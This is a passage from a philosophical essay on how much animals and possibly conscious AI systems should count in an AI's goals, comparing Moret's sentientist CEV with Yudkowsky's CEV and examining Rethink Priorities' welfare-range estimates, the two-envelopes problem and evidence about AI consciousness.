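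The principle gives equal weight only to like interests. If a hen's pain is as intense as a person's and lasts as long, it counts equally. But a person also has interests that a hen lacks, such as learning to read or keeping a promise. Equal concern can therefore require different things for different beings, such as schooling for a child and room to spread her wings for a hen. The principle fixes only one of the three factors in a being's weight, the group multiplier, which is 1 for every sentient being. The other two, the probability of sentience and the welfare range, must be estimated from evidence.

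The principle of equal consideration weighs how much each being stands to gain or lose, rather than giving each one a vote. Suppose that in the running example the only choice is between leaving things as they are and plan B, which gives each of the 1,000 people +0.2 and each of the 10,000 hens −0.1. If every being voted for its own good, plan B would lose by 10,000 to 1,000. Under equal consideration, if hens have a weight of 0.1, they lose 100 in total while the people gain 200, so plan B goes ahead. At 0.332, the Rethink Priorities median for chickens, the hens lose 332, so plan B is rejected. When interests conflict, relieving the greater suffering takes priority, according to an Oxford University Press summary of Singer's argument, so one animal in agony can come before several people who are slightly uncomfortable.

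### The case for a sentientist CEV

Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (SCEV). Under SCEV, a superintelligence would do what all sentient beings, present and future, would agree that they want if they had much longer to think and better conditions to think in. His argument for preferring it to CEV runs roughly as follows:

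1. It would be wrong to build a CEV that consulted only men, or only the chief executive of the AI company, if we could build one that consulted everybody. The people left out might suffer for it.
2. CEV leaves out non-humans, who can also suffer for it, so there is the same kind of reason against CEV.
3. Non-humans are in more danger than excluded humans would be, because humans care less about them and because it is easier to make them suffer on an enormous scale.
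4. Suffering on that scale would be so bad that even a modest chance of it is a very strong reason to choose differently.
5. Any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient faces this danger, so it belongs in the extrapolation base, the set of beings whose idealised wishes the system consults.

Idealised men may come to care about women as much as about themselves, and an idealised chief executive may turn out to be exceptionally good, but few people would think this hope a good enough reason to leave women out. Women's interests would count under a men-only CEV only through men's concern for them, just as a pig's interests count under CEV only through human concern. A critic could object that women have views about how the world should go, which a men-only CEV would ignore, whereas pigs have none. But Moret rests the comparison mainly on the harm that those left out would probably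 suffer, and pigs could suffer such harm too.

Moret expects excluded animals to fare worse than excluded humans, partly because people care most about those who are close and similar to them, and a hen or a digital mind is further from any human than other humans are. He also points to how humans treat farmed animals. We inflict severe suffering on vast numbers of them, and kill nearly all of them before adulthood, for a pleasure of taste that he calls almost negligible. If men had treated everyone else this way, he argues, we would trust a men-only CEV less than we do now, and by the same reasoning we should trust CEV less with animals. This seems right, but farming shows what people do when meat is cheap and slaughterhouses are out of sight. Extrapolation is meant to change those conditions, so the record is stronger evidence about actual humans than about idealised ones.

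The fourth step concerns suffering risks, or s-risks, which are events that would cause far more suffering than there has been on Earth so far. Moret describes several ways a civilisation with a superintelligence could cause one. People might spread wildlife to other planets because they value life or find nature beautiful, or a badly cleaned spacecraft might carry microbes that evolve into sentient animals. Researchers might simulate history or ecosystems in so much detail that the simulated creatures feel pain. The superintelligence might create programs inside itself that suffer, if suffering proved useful for controlling them, as it apparently did in natural selection. Some people might also simulate suffering for entertainment, but most of these cases require only indifference to suffering.

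Non-humans are also easier to victimize. Copying a digital mind would take far fewer resources than raising a human. A population of wild animals can suffer for millions of years without anyone managing it, whereas humans in that position would try to take control, improve their lives or stop having children. Humans can also report pain, while a planner who is unsure whether an insect or a program feels anything may go ahead in the hope that it doesn't.

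For this outcome to occur, idealised humans would have to neglect non-humans, the civilisation would have to expand or run simulations on a huge scale, and the resulting lives would have to contain a great deal of suffering. Moret gives no probabilities for these conditions, but he thinks the chance of all three is at least non-negligible. That is enough for his argument because the outcome would be so bad, provided that SCEV does not carry a similar risk.

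The rule for which beings to include follows from the same concern with risk. Yudkowsky treats the possibility that we are wrong about mammals as a reason to leave them out. Moret replies that some chance of harming a being is worse than no chance, so we do not need certainty before we take it into account. The rule determines only which beings count, not how much each species should count. It also depends on the assumption that non-human suffering matters, which Moret mostly leaves others to defend. Someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion, but none of Yudkowsky's replies depends on rejecting it.

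### Extrapolating a squirrel

SCEV would use the same method as CEV, extrapolating a model of the squirrel's mind without altering the squirrel itself. Moret uses this point to answer the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who objects that CEV would replace present-day humanity with a version designed by an AI. If the better-informed models wished to improve real humans or animals, they could ask for gradual changes so that each individual survives.

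Moret argues that if the procedure works for human minds, it should also work for simpler ones. Every sentient being at least wants to have good experiences and avoid bad ones. A squirrel cannot reflect on its values, but no human can work out their own extrapolated volition either, and in both cases the model supplies the missing ability.

This does not address a difficulty that CEV already has with infants. One of its conditions is that people become more like the people they wish they were, and a squirrel, like a six-month-old, has no such wish. More knowledge would refine the opinions about justice, family and the future that an adult's model starts with, but a squirrel's model starts with almost no such opinions, so nearly all its eventual views on how the world should go would come from the upgrade. Moret admits that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look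 like, but he thinks including them is worth the uncertainty.

### Yudkowsky's three replies

On the Arbital page, Yudkowsky gives three reasons for leaving mammals out of the extrapolation base:

- Whoever wants to include them could be wrong. If they are right, extrapolated humans will come to agree and will act on it. If they are wrong, including mammals from the start makes the mistake permanent.
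- Even if animals' welfare matters, their extrapolated wishes may be very strange. Animals might outvote humans and choose a world in which they become "God-Emperors" who rule over other, suffering animals.
- People disagree about animals, and the way to avoid a fight is to give each person an equal share of influence. Those who care about animals can spend some of theirs on protecting them.

Yudkowsky concedes that the first two reasons alone would also justify the builders in extrapolating only themselves, since other people's wishes might also contain something horrible.

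For humans, Yudkowsky proposes a series of checks in case 90% of people, however long they reflected, would approve of a world where they could own artificial people and hurt them. The system first works out what everyone's extrapolated volitions agree on. The extrapolated volitions of the project's contributors then accept or reject the result but cannot edit it. If they reject it, the system tries again without the parts of people that would, given unchecked power, ignore the wishes and welfare of others. If the contributors' volitions reject this version too, the AI shuts down. Yudkowsky then asks why the builders should not start with a CEV of all animals, subject to the same checks. He answers by returning to his third reason and adds that mammals can neither support the project nor fight it.

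The first reply is stronger if one accepts the theory of ethics behind CEV. On that theory, what is right is what we would want after ideal reflection, so if extrapolated humans decide not to protect mammals, then, Yudkowsky writes, "it wasn't right". But as Arbital states the theory, what a speaker means by "right" depends on that speaker's own extrapolated volition, which may differ from humanity's. Yudkowsky accepts this in the case of the artificial people, saying that the minority need not regard the majority's verdict as better than its own. An advocate for animals can say the same. Moret's objection works whatever theory of ethics is true. Extrapolated humans might fail to correct the omission, and in the men-only case nobody would take that risk if there were an alternative. The reply gives some reason to hope that CEV would protect animals, but it does not make leaving them out safe.

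The third reply contains two claims, one about fairness and one about power. Suppose each person has 100 points of influence. Someone who uses 60 of them to protect hens has 40 left for everything else she cares about, while her indifferent neighbour still has all 100. Yudkowsky finds this reasonable, because the programmers have no particular reason to listen to her over the neighbour. The arrangement looks less fair in a men-only CEV, because men who defended women would have less say over everything else. It treats protecting others as a personal taste that people must use their own share of influence to satisfy. When Yudkowsky discusses the artificial people, he himself asks about fairness to those being hurt, although they have no vote either.

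To the claim that mammals lack the power to obstruct the project, Moret answers that the same is true of young children, people who have never heard of AI, and people whose severe disabilities prevent them from expressing a view, all of whom Yudkowsky would include. If leaving these people out would make the builders "jerks", Moret sees no reason why leaving out animals would not make them jerks too. He adds that earlier decision-makers might have left out many powerless humans without feeling they were doing wrong. He also argues from the all-affected principle that every sentient being a superintelligence could harm has a democratic claim to representation. He thinks the fact that most voters would reject SCEV is no objection to it if the animals were entitled to a say in the first place.

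Moret is right that having no power is not a moral ground for exclusion. But Yudkowsky also needs a boundary that people will accept without fighting, and power does matter for that. Most children have parents who would object to their exclusion, while far fewer people would object on behalf of a rat. Yudkowsky also claims that "everyone now alive" is the simpler rule. Moret correctly replies that consulting one person would be simpler still, but no better. However, Yudkowsky values simplicity because it helps people agree, and few people would agree to a system that consulted only one of them.

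### Predators and the very small

Moret applies the second reply, about strange wishes, to predators. A lion's extrapolated volition might still favour hunting, but he answers that the extrapolation base would also include its prey. The wish to be free of intense suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have, and in an s-risk astronomical numbers of victims would have it. Under CEV, only humans who happened to care about the victims would oppose such an outcome. He therefore judges the danger from predators negligible, and much smaller than the danger from leaving animals out.

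This is a good answer to Yudkowsky's example, in which the God-Emperors rule over animals that suffer. It works only if the system counts how strongly each being wants something, as CEV does, and recognises the victims as sentient. A superintelligence that did not notice that its own internal programs could suffer would not consult them. Moret accepts that a system might miss suffering in very alien minds, which weakens his claim that SCEV would make s-risks from the superintelligence's own actions almost impossible.

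His answer does less to protect humans from an outcome that involves no suffering. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each living person. If an ant's wishes counted for a millionth of a person's, ants together would still have two and a half times as much influence as humanity. Ants' extrapolated volitions might include nothing cruel, only a planet that suited ants, but that could be compatible with painless human extinction. Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the research organisation Wild Animal Initiative, uses the phrase "tyranny of the tiny" for this danger. At the extreme, a system that optimised the world for marine copepods, crustaceans a millimetre or so long, might treat the death of all humans as minor collateral damage. SCEV looks for agreement among volitions, so it would seek an outcome that satisfied both humans and ants, but humans could lose if no such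 outcome existed.

### A voice or a weight

Much of this trouble comes from consulting animals' idealised wishes about what the system should do. A designer could instead give weight to their welfare. In the running example, the system would still consult only the 1,000 people's wishes, but each plan's score would include the hens' gains and losses. The designer would need to know how bad the cage is for a hen, but not what she would think about the future of the galaxy if she were vastly more intelligent.

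Yudkowsky's second reply has little force against this design, because he objects only to consulting animals' extrapolated wishes, not to caring about their welfare. Moret's argument keeps most of its force. He expects the victims' desire not to suffer to prevent astronomical suffering, and a system that gave weight to their suffering directly would have the same reason to prevent it. The rest of the squirrel's extrapolated volition adds uncertainty and little protection.

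Giving welfare a weight also requires someone to decide in advance what is good for each kind of being and how to measure it, and the system may then keep that decision permanently. Yudkowsky refused to write even a bill of rights for humans into CEV, and a theory of animal welfare would be at least as hard to get right. Numbers also remain a problem, because a maximiser that gives each copepod a tiny weight may still act mostly for the benefit of copepods, whether it consults their wishes or only counts their comfort. Eckerström Liedholm therefore advises against writing a strong utilitarian commitment to animals into an AI's final goals. He wants a middle course in which the system ignores neither animals nor humans. One version would let humans decide most questions but forbid the system to create or spread severe suffering. This limit would not lead the system to rebuild the world for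 the most numerous species, but it would also do little for animals that are already suffering in the wild.

### What people would want after reflection

The disagreement between CEV and SCEV depends mainly on whether human values, after reflection, would protect non-humans. If they would, CEV would produce most of what Moret wants without including the values of non-humans themselves. Otherwise, the first of Yudkowsky's replies fails, and the people who use their influence to protect animals may not have enough of it.

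There is most reason for optimism about farmed animals, since a determined minority such as vegans could probably protect them under CEV. RobertM, a developer of the discussion site LessWrong, expects cheap and far better cultured meat to replace most farming. Even if a few people still raised animals for food, he argues, almost nobody would want those animals to suffer, and preventing their suffering would cost next to nothing. But he adds that if people build the system in a way that locks in values they would reject on reflection, and those values lead to huge amounts of animal suffering, preventing this matters more than anything else one could do for animals in the future.

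Wild animals are a harder case. Suppose a company builds a superintelligence that follows humanity's CEV exactly as intended, and factory farms disappear. Some people may still want parts of the Earth left in their natural state, however long they think about it. Others may want to live as herders among real, unmodified animals for as long as the universe lasts. They can want these things without wanting any animal to suffer. But wild nature contains parasites, starvation and young that mostly die soon after birth, and someone who values it because humans do not interfere with it will not accept a painless imitation.

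CEV leaves pizza toppings alone because people go on disagreeing about them, and it may leave a wild valley alone for the same reason. It also requires more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. This helps animals when someone proposes taking wildlife to Mars, because a determined minority may be able to stop the project. But it can work against animals in the valley, because relieving their suffering requires that greater agreement, and people who love wilderness can block it. People who care about the animals could offer wilderness lovers something they want more in exchange. This would work with those who see wilderness as one pleasure among many, but probably not with those who consider it sacred.

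In *CEV*, an early critique that draws on utilitarian ethics, Brian Tomasik expects conflicts of this kind to survive reflection. He lists people who want to spread life through the universe regardless of suffering, people who want nature left free of interference, and people who would create new universes in a laboratory because it would be cool. Some may change their minds when they learn what their wishes involve, but he compares the rest to the two sides of the abortion debate, who still disagree after long thought. He also calls the choice of whose minds to extrapolate arbitrary, since any line already expresses the values of whoever draws it. He later became more sympathetic to the spirit of CEV as a compromise between value systems, but still worried about its conclusions.

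A commenter on his essay replied that far more people care about animals' feelings than about "the aesthetics of brutality in nature", and that people who buy factory-farmed meat also pass laws against cruelty. Another participant answered that hundreds of organisations worked to preserve the environment and almost none to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Both observations are accurate enough about people who have hardly thought about the subject, but we cannot infer from them which attitude the same people would give up if they understood how most wild animals live and die.

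EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) asked participants to debate the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals", where AGI means AI that can match humans at almost any intellectual task. Eckerström Liedholm put the probability at about 30%. He thinks farming may well become obsolete, but he sees less reason to expect help for wild animals. He adds that, for anyone mainly concerned with suffering, the possible harm exceeds the possible benefit, because the number of animals on Earth cannot fall below zero, while people could seed a very large number of planets with life. However, his estimate is for an AI whose values are close to those of an average person today, not for CEV, and he counts a future as good for humans even if it is only as good as the present. He would be more hopeful if people's values could go on developing after AGI arrives, and extrapolation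 is supposed to develop them.

Even someone who is pessimistic about reflection has reasons to hesitate over SCEV, and Moret gives several himself. A system that values digital minds may create enormous numbers of them, and if it then misjudges what they feel, the result could be worse than if it had never cared about them. An error that reversed the system's goal would also do more damage the more accurately the goal described what every sentient being wants. And if some of the people in control strongly prefer CEV, trying to impose SCEV could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off than under CEV. Moret therefore concludes only that whoever chooses between the two should count the danger to non-humans as a very strong reason in favour of SCEV, not that anyone should try to build it.

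## Weighting by consciousness

Giving hens standing leaves open how much each hen counts. A common answer is that hens count for less than people because they are less conscious, but this claim can mean several things. A hen may be less likely than a person to have experiences at all. She may have them, but only dimly. Her worst pain may be milder than a person's worst pain. Her pain may also be as bad as a person's and still matter less because of the kind of being she is. Each of these would justify a weight below 1, but evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

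### Four reasons for a lower weight

The case for weighting by the probability of consciousness is that a planner has to act before science settles who is conscious. In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, asks whether an elephant that is 90% likely to matter should get more weight than an ant that is 10% likely to, on top of any difference in how much they can suffer. A planner who maximises expected welfare has to give the elephant that extra weight.

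The main objection is that multiplying by a probability gives a gamble the same value as a certain benefit. Suppose hens certainly feel, with half the human range. Plan C, which gives each of the 10,000 hens +0.5, is then worth 2,500. Now suppose there is only a 50% chance that hens feel anything, but if they do, they have the full human range. The expected total is still 2,500, but there is a 50% chance that plan C helps nobody. Including more hens does not reduce this risk, because if one healthy hen feels nothing, the others probably feel nothing either. In May 2026 Rethink Priorities launched a fund that divides donations between causes for humans and for animals. The fund's *Methodology* keeps the probability that an animal matters separate from the animal's weight if it does, so that the two cases can have different values under risk-averse views.

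Weighting by degree of consciousness appeals to people who think that consciousness developed gradually. Integrated information theory treats consciousness as a quantity that depends on how far the parts of a system work as a single whole. Brain size is a cruder measure. Tomasik, in *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, mentions a puzzle that favours it. If someone slowly separates the parts of one brain until there are two minds, a rule that counts minds has to jump from one to two at some point, while a rule that counts brain matter does not. An argument against weighting by brain size is that an organism acts as a unit, however many neurons contribute to its decision. Tomasik also considers giving each organism a fixed amount of weight plus an amount for brain size, much as the US Congress represents states both equally and by population. But the fixed amount would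 make up nearly all of a tiny creature's weight, so an insect would count about as much as a bacterium.

The main objection to weighting by degree of consciousness is that a more conscious being does not necessarily feel more. Someone lying in a dark room with a migraine may be aware of little except the pain, yet feel more intensely than someone who takes in a wide mountain view with only mild pleasure. Neuron counts are also a poor measure for anyone who wants to rank humans highest, since elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do.

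A planner who weights by welfare range looks at intensity of feeling directly, so pain of a given intensity counts equally in any animal. But intensity is hard to measure. *Welfare comparisons within and across species* explains that the data fit more than one conclusion. If one animal's stress response is twice as strong as another's, it may be suffering twice as much, or its body may react more strongly to the same suffering. Scientists can assume that similar animals show similar feelings in similar ways, but this assumption is safer for two hens than for a hen and a shrimp.

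The philosopher Shelly Kagan defends weighting by moral status in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He accepts that animals count, but thinks that a harm of a given size matters less when it happens to a being of lower status, and that status depends on mental capacities such as self-awareness, planning and autonomous choice. One of his arguments starts from the view, which many people hold, that we have more reason to help those who have less. Even a fortunate mouse has far less welfare than most people, so if welfare counted equally whoever had it, we ought to divert resources from people to mice on a huge scale. Kagan finds this absurd and concludes that the mouse has a weaker claim. However, a system that maximises aggregate welfare does not favour the worse off, so this argument gives its designer little reason to discount for status.

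The main objection to Kagan's hierarchy is that capacities also vary among humans, and that some beings may have more of them than any human. Kagan responds to the first point by giving extra status to a severely disabled human who could have become a person with full capacities, as no hen could. This does not address beings with greater capacities than ours. Baum points out that if humans deserve a larger vote than animals because they are more cognitively sophisticated, then a superintelligent AI deserves a larger vote than humans. His argument is about votes, but it applies equally to the weight of welfare. Sebo also finds it implausible that beings of roughly human size and number just happen to be "the magic recipe". Kagan favours a few broad levels of status in practice, so a defender could put both humans and advanced AI on the top level. This avoids Baum's conclusion, but the defender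 still has to explain why extra capacities stop mattering once a being reaches the human level.

In the formula for a weight, status takes the place of the group multiplier, but it depends on what an individual can do rather than which group it belongs to. A designer who gives hens both a small welfare range and a low status because their minds are simple has discounted them twice for the same reason. That may be defensible, but the designer needs a separate argument for each discount.

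### How Rethink Priorities estimates welfare ranges

The most detailed attempt to measure welfare ranges is Rethink Priorities' Moral Weight Project, which brought together philosophers, neuroscientists, comparative psychologists and animal welfare scientists for 20 months. The philosopher Bob Fischer led it and edited the resulting book, *Weighing Animal Welfare* (2024). The team assumed hedonism, the view that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences affect welfare. As Rethink Priorities describes the method, it had six steps:

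1. Ask what pleasure and pain are for. They may tell an animal how good or bad something is, let it compare unlike options, or help it learn.
2. List traits that would probably accompany stronger feelings if those theories are right. One example is reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else.
3. Search the scientific literature for more than 90 such traits in 11 farmed species, and record whether each species probably has the trait, probably lacks it, or is unknown.
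4. Turn the results into welfare ranges with several models, and use random simulation to combine them into a distribution for each species.
5. Adjust for the possibility that some animals experience more in each second than humans do. The proxy is the speed at which a flickering light starts to look steady. The team put a 70% chance on morally relevant differences in the rate of experience, and a 40% chance on flicker speed roughly tracking them.
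6. Multiply by the probability that the species is sentient.

The team left out four of its models. One might have looked like stacking the deck in favour of animals, one was missing too much data, and two needed further assumptions. These are the results for some of the species, with a human at 1:

| Species | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
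| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The figure for chickens compares how intense a chicken's experiences and a person's can be at a given moment, so it does not mean that three chickens are worth one person. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the total capacity for welfare of a human who lives for 80. Lifespan matters to a planner deciding which lives to create, but not to one deciding whether to relieve a hen's pain today.

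The intervals are very wide, and some extend above 1 because a few animals may experience time faster than we do. Rethink Priorities calls the estimates placeholders, though the best available, and finds it implausible that bees score above salmon. It is more confident about the rough size of the welfare ranges. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it gives a 65% chance that the welfare ranges of humans and the vertebrates it studied are within a factor of ten of one another.

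In the running example, where every person has a weight of 1 and each hen has a weight of h, plan B scores 200 − 1,000h and plan C scores 5,000h. At the median weight for chickens, plan C wins by 1,660 to −132. At the 95th percentile it wins by 4,345 to −669, but at the 5th percentile plan B wins by 198 to 10. The plans tie when h is 1/30, or about 0.033, which lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles.

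Only a large change in assumptions would reverse the result at the median. Rethink Priorities estimates that rejecting hedonism would cut its figures by about two-thirds, but not by much more. A hen's weight would then be about 0.11, and plan C would still win by roughly 553 to 89. A discount for status could reverse the result. If a designer who accepts the median weight of 0.332 also gives hens a status of 0.1, a number chosen only for illustration, their weight falls to 0.0332 and plan B wins by 166.8 to 166.

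Critics doubt that the method is neutral. *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?* identifies four points at which the project's choices favoured animals. In the discussion, one commenter asks for a reason to think another team would find that chickens feel pain much less intensely than humans, or for a principled way to discount evidence from behaviour. The evidence itself is also biased. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* notes that researchers rarely have evidence that an animal lacks a trait, and that many of the least-studied traits are emotional. The team partly offsets this by treating missing data as evidence against sentience and for a larger gap with humans. The criticism does not seem strong enough to lower the estimate for chickens to 1/30, which would require showing that the median is ten times too high. It matters more for species whose estimates are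 already close to 1/30.

The book gives mean estimates of 0.44 for pigs, 0.40 for chickens, 0.24 for carp, 0.27 for shrimp and 0.073 for black soldier flies, and Fischer has said that his team now stands behind only what it published there. The change from the earlier estimates makes little difference for chickens but a large one for shrimp. Suppose the 10,000 animals in the running example were shrimp, with the same gains and losses. Plan B would win by 169 to 155 with the earlier median of 0.031, but plan C would win by 1,350 to −70 with the book's 0.27. Fischer calls the book's results tentative and a proof of concept, and a system that treated either figure for shrimp as settled would be far too confident.

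### The two-envelopes problem

A planner who is unsure of a weight might simply average the possibilities. Suppose a designer thinks that a hen's weight is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1. The average is 0.505. But the designer could just as well ask how many hens a person is worth. The answer is 100 or 1, with an average of 50.5, which gives a hen a weight of 1/50.5, or about 0.02. The switching point of 1/30 lies between these two averages, so the choice of unit decides the policy:

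| | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|
| Human units, if a hen is worth 0.01 | 190 | 50 |
| Human units, if a hen is worth 1 | −800 | 5,000 |
| Human units, average | −305 | 2,525 |
| Hen units, if a person is worth 100 | 19,000 | 5,000 |
| Hen units, if a person is worth 1 | −800 | 5,000 |
| Hen units, average | 9,100 | 5,000 |

In either unit, plan B is better if hens matter little, and plan C is better if they matter as much as people. But the choice of unit changes which mistake counts as worse. In human units, a person always counts for 1, so far more is at stake if hens matter a lot. In hen units, a hen always counts for 1, so plan B's benefit to people is 100 times as large if hens matter little as it is if they matter as much as people.

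The name comes from an older puzzle in which you hold one of two envelopes, and one contains twice as much money as the other. If yours contains x, the other seems equally likely to contain x/2 or 2x, which averages 1.25x. It therefore seems that you should swap, and then, by the same reasoning, swap back. Shiller (2024), in *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights*, describes a common diagnosis, that x stands for different amounts in the two cases. If the envelopes contain $10 and $20, x is $20 when swapping loses money and $10 when it gains money, so you would gain or lose the same $10.

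Holden Karnofsky described the problem for animals in a 2018 post on how the grant-maker Open Philanthropy should divide its money. He compared two views, one that a chicken is worth at least 1% of a human and another that it is worth nothing. If value is measured in human units, a 10% chance that the first view is right gives a chicken a weight of at least 0.1%, which would probably direct a lot of money to chickens. If value is measured in chicken units, the second view makes a human worth an astronomical number of chickens, so a 10% chance that it is right has almost the same effect as being certain of it.

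Tomasik argues that the problem can be solved when the uncertainty is about facts, but not when it is about values. Suppose a designer measures pleasure by the firing of neurons in particular parts of the brain, and knows the figure for humans but not for elephants. Because the human figure is fixed, averaging in human units is correct. But if the designer doesn't know whether brain size matters morally, the average is over two theories of value. Multiplying all of one theory's numbers by 1,000 doesn't change what that theory recommends, but it does change the average, so the choice of scale can make the option that either theory ranks highest win. Harsanyi's theorem left a similar gap, because it did not supply a common unit for comparing individuals' utilities.

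One proposed solution is to hold the value of human experience fixed and measure a hen's against it. In *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*, St. Jules (2024) argues that most uncertainty about animals is factual. We care about suffering because of how it feels to us, and learning how the brain produces it would not change how much our own suffering matters. We don't know to what extent hens feel something similar. Human experience is therefore the natural unit, and the average in the example is 0.505. Hen units have no such basis, because we understand a hen's feelings only by comparison with our own. Using hen units also requires dividing by zero if hens might feel nothing at all.

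Shiller defends the Moral Weight Project in a similar way, arguing that its models all set humans at 1 and differ in how they relate traits to feelings, not in what they treat as valuable. This seems right if 0.01 and 1 are two estimates of how much a hen can feel. But if the designer believes that hens feel as intensely as people, and that 0.01 is a status discount of the kind Kagan defends, then pricking a finger shows how it feels but not whether the same feeling matters less in a hen. St. Jules also accepts that we have several human reference points, such as pains and considered preferences, and are unsure how much each matters relative to the others. He suggests combining these with a method that needs no common unit, such as a moral parliament.

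In a moral parliament, each moral view gets influence according to how plausible it is, and representatives of the views bargain with one another. Tomasik prefers this solution too. Open Philanthropy planned something similar, with separate budgets for different worldviews. In Karnofsky's example, campaigns for cage-free eggs improve 1,000 years of chicken life per dollar, while good health charities improve one year of human life for every $500. If a chicken-year is worth 0.5% of a human-year, the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective. A rare chance to improve 2 million human-years for $1 million would be 1,000 times better than the usual health charity, but less than half as good as the campaigns. A donor who relied on the average weight would pass it up, while a donor with a separate budget for humans could take it.

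The running example is harder for a parliament, because it can't split the choice between plans B and C as it could split a budget. If half the parliament gives hens a weight of 0.01 and the other half gives them 1, the halves want different plans and have to draw lots or trade this decision for another. Rethink Priorities is unsure which of six methods for settling disagreements between worldviews is best, so it combines their allocations.

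A related mistake is to multiply a possible advantage by its probability and ignore the case where the advantage doesn't hold. *Multiplier Arguments are often flawed* gives an example in which hedonism has a 50% chance of being true and, if it is true, giving to animal welfare does 500 times as much good as giving to global health. Multiplying the two numbers suggests that animal welfare is at least 250 times better. But if hedonism is false, global health does 1,000 units of good and animal welfare does 1. If global health does 1 unit and animal welfare does 500 when hedonism is true, global health does more good on average, by 500.5 units to 250.5.

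### Evidence about AI systems

Consciousness is harder to judge in AI systems than in hens, because hens share brains, nerves and a long evolutionary history with humans and AI systems do not. An AI system's claim or denial that it is conscious is weak evidence on its own. Sebo notes that language models produce text by predicting words, and that AI companies have trained many of them to deny being conscious.

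In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed assessing AI systems for consciousness by how they work instead of by the text they produce. Their working assumption is that consciousness depends on performing the right computations, whatever the system is made of. They derive 14 indicator properties from leading scientific theories of consciousness. For example, global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared space with limited capacity and is broadcast from there to the specialised parts of the mind. An assessor applying this theory checks a system's design for specialised modules, a bottleneck and a broadcast to all the modules. Other indicators include feedback loops in perception, monitoring of the system's own states, and learning to pursue goals. The more indicators a system has, the better a candidate it is for consciousness. Butlin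 and colleagues concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one.

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, object that this method cannot give a verdict until we know which theory is correct. That is true of a yes-or-no verdict, but a weight requires only a probability, which an assessor can estimate by dividing credence among the theories. Rethink Priorities developed a Digital Consciousness Model in 2025 that combines theories in this way. Its first results, published in early 2026, were evidence against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but this evidence was not decisive and was much weaker than the evidence against consciousness in simpler AI systems. These assessments concern models from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about features that developers have added since.

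Sebo and Long estimated the chance that some AI system will be conscious by 2030. They listed conditions that various theories treat as necessary, such as a body, self-awareness, a global workspace or a brain made of biological neurons. For each one, they estimated how likely it is to be necessary and how likely it is that no AI system will meet it by 2030. Sebo says it takes surprisingly sceptical assumptions to bring the chance of a conscious and sentient AI below one in 1,000. Being 80% sure that consciousness requires biological neurons is not enough on its own, because it leaves a 20% chance that it doesn't. Someone with that view would also have to put the chance of an AI meeting all the other conditions below 0.5%. Sebo describes the model as a proof of concept, and the individual probabilities are largely judgement.

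None of this provides a welfare range. Shiller would not simply extend the Moral Weight Project's method to non-biological systems, with good reason. Reversal learning in a hen suggests something about her feelings because her nervous system is related to ours, but an engineer can train a simple program to do it without giving us much reason to think the program feels anything. A designer may therefore have a rough probability that an AI system is conscious but almost no evidence about how strong its feelings would be.

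### Very small probabilities

Sebo argues that a being merits moral consideration if there is a "non-negligible chance" that it matters. He compares this to drunk driving, which is wrong even if the chance of killing someone is only one in 1,000. The analogy supports taking small risks seriously, but estimates of the risk from drunk driving are based on long experience of crashes, and nobody has a comparable record of conscious programs.

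An aggregate-welfare maximiser faces a difficulty when it multiplies small probabilities by enormous numbers. Suppose ten trillion simple programs each have a one-in-a-billion chance of having a full human welfare range. Together they would have the same expected weight as 10,000 people. That is ten times the human population of the running example, so the system might devote itself to programs that almost certainly feel nothing.

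A cut-off would prevent this. If the system ignored any being whose chance of sentience was below one in 1,000, the programs would not count. Hens still would, and insects probably would too, since Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for a probability below 30% for the farmed vertebrates it studied or below 1% for the invertebrates. But a fixed cut-off can make the system ignore a large risk. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of program, each with an independent one-in-2,000 chance of being sentient. The system would ignore every kind, although the chance that at least one of them is sentient is about 39%.

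In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch instead asks whether evidence supports a realistic possibility that a being is sentient. If it does, he argues, society should take precautions in proportion to the risk, with panels of citizens discussing which ones. This keeps a made-up probability from dominating a decision merely because the population is huge. The approach suits public policy well, but it doesn't produce a number that a maximiser could include in its sum.

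Some tiny probabilities also raise the two-envelopes problem. Tomasik considers whether processes as simple as the interactions of atoms might matter morally. These interactions are so numerous that it may seem prudent to act as if they do. But the question is partly about what to value, so one can also hold the value of atoms fixed and ask whether intelligent minds matter enormously more, in which case it seems prudent to favour the minds. Small probabilities that something is sentient, where sentience is a well-defined matter of fact, do not have this problem, and a maximiser has no principled reason to round them down to zero. It does have good reason to distrust probabilities based on almost no evidence, especially when the whole result would depend on one of them.

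### Standing without feeling

Weights based on welfare ranges give no weight to a being that feels neither pleasure nor pain. The philosopher David Chalmers challenges this with what he calls Vulcans, after the unemotional species in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans are conscious, and they see, think and make plans, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. Chalmers thinks it would plainly be wrong to kill one to save a little time on the way to work. If he is right, a conscious being can have moral standing even if it feels no pleasure or pain, and a system that counts only pleasure and pain wrongly leaves it out.

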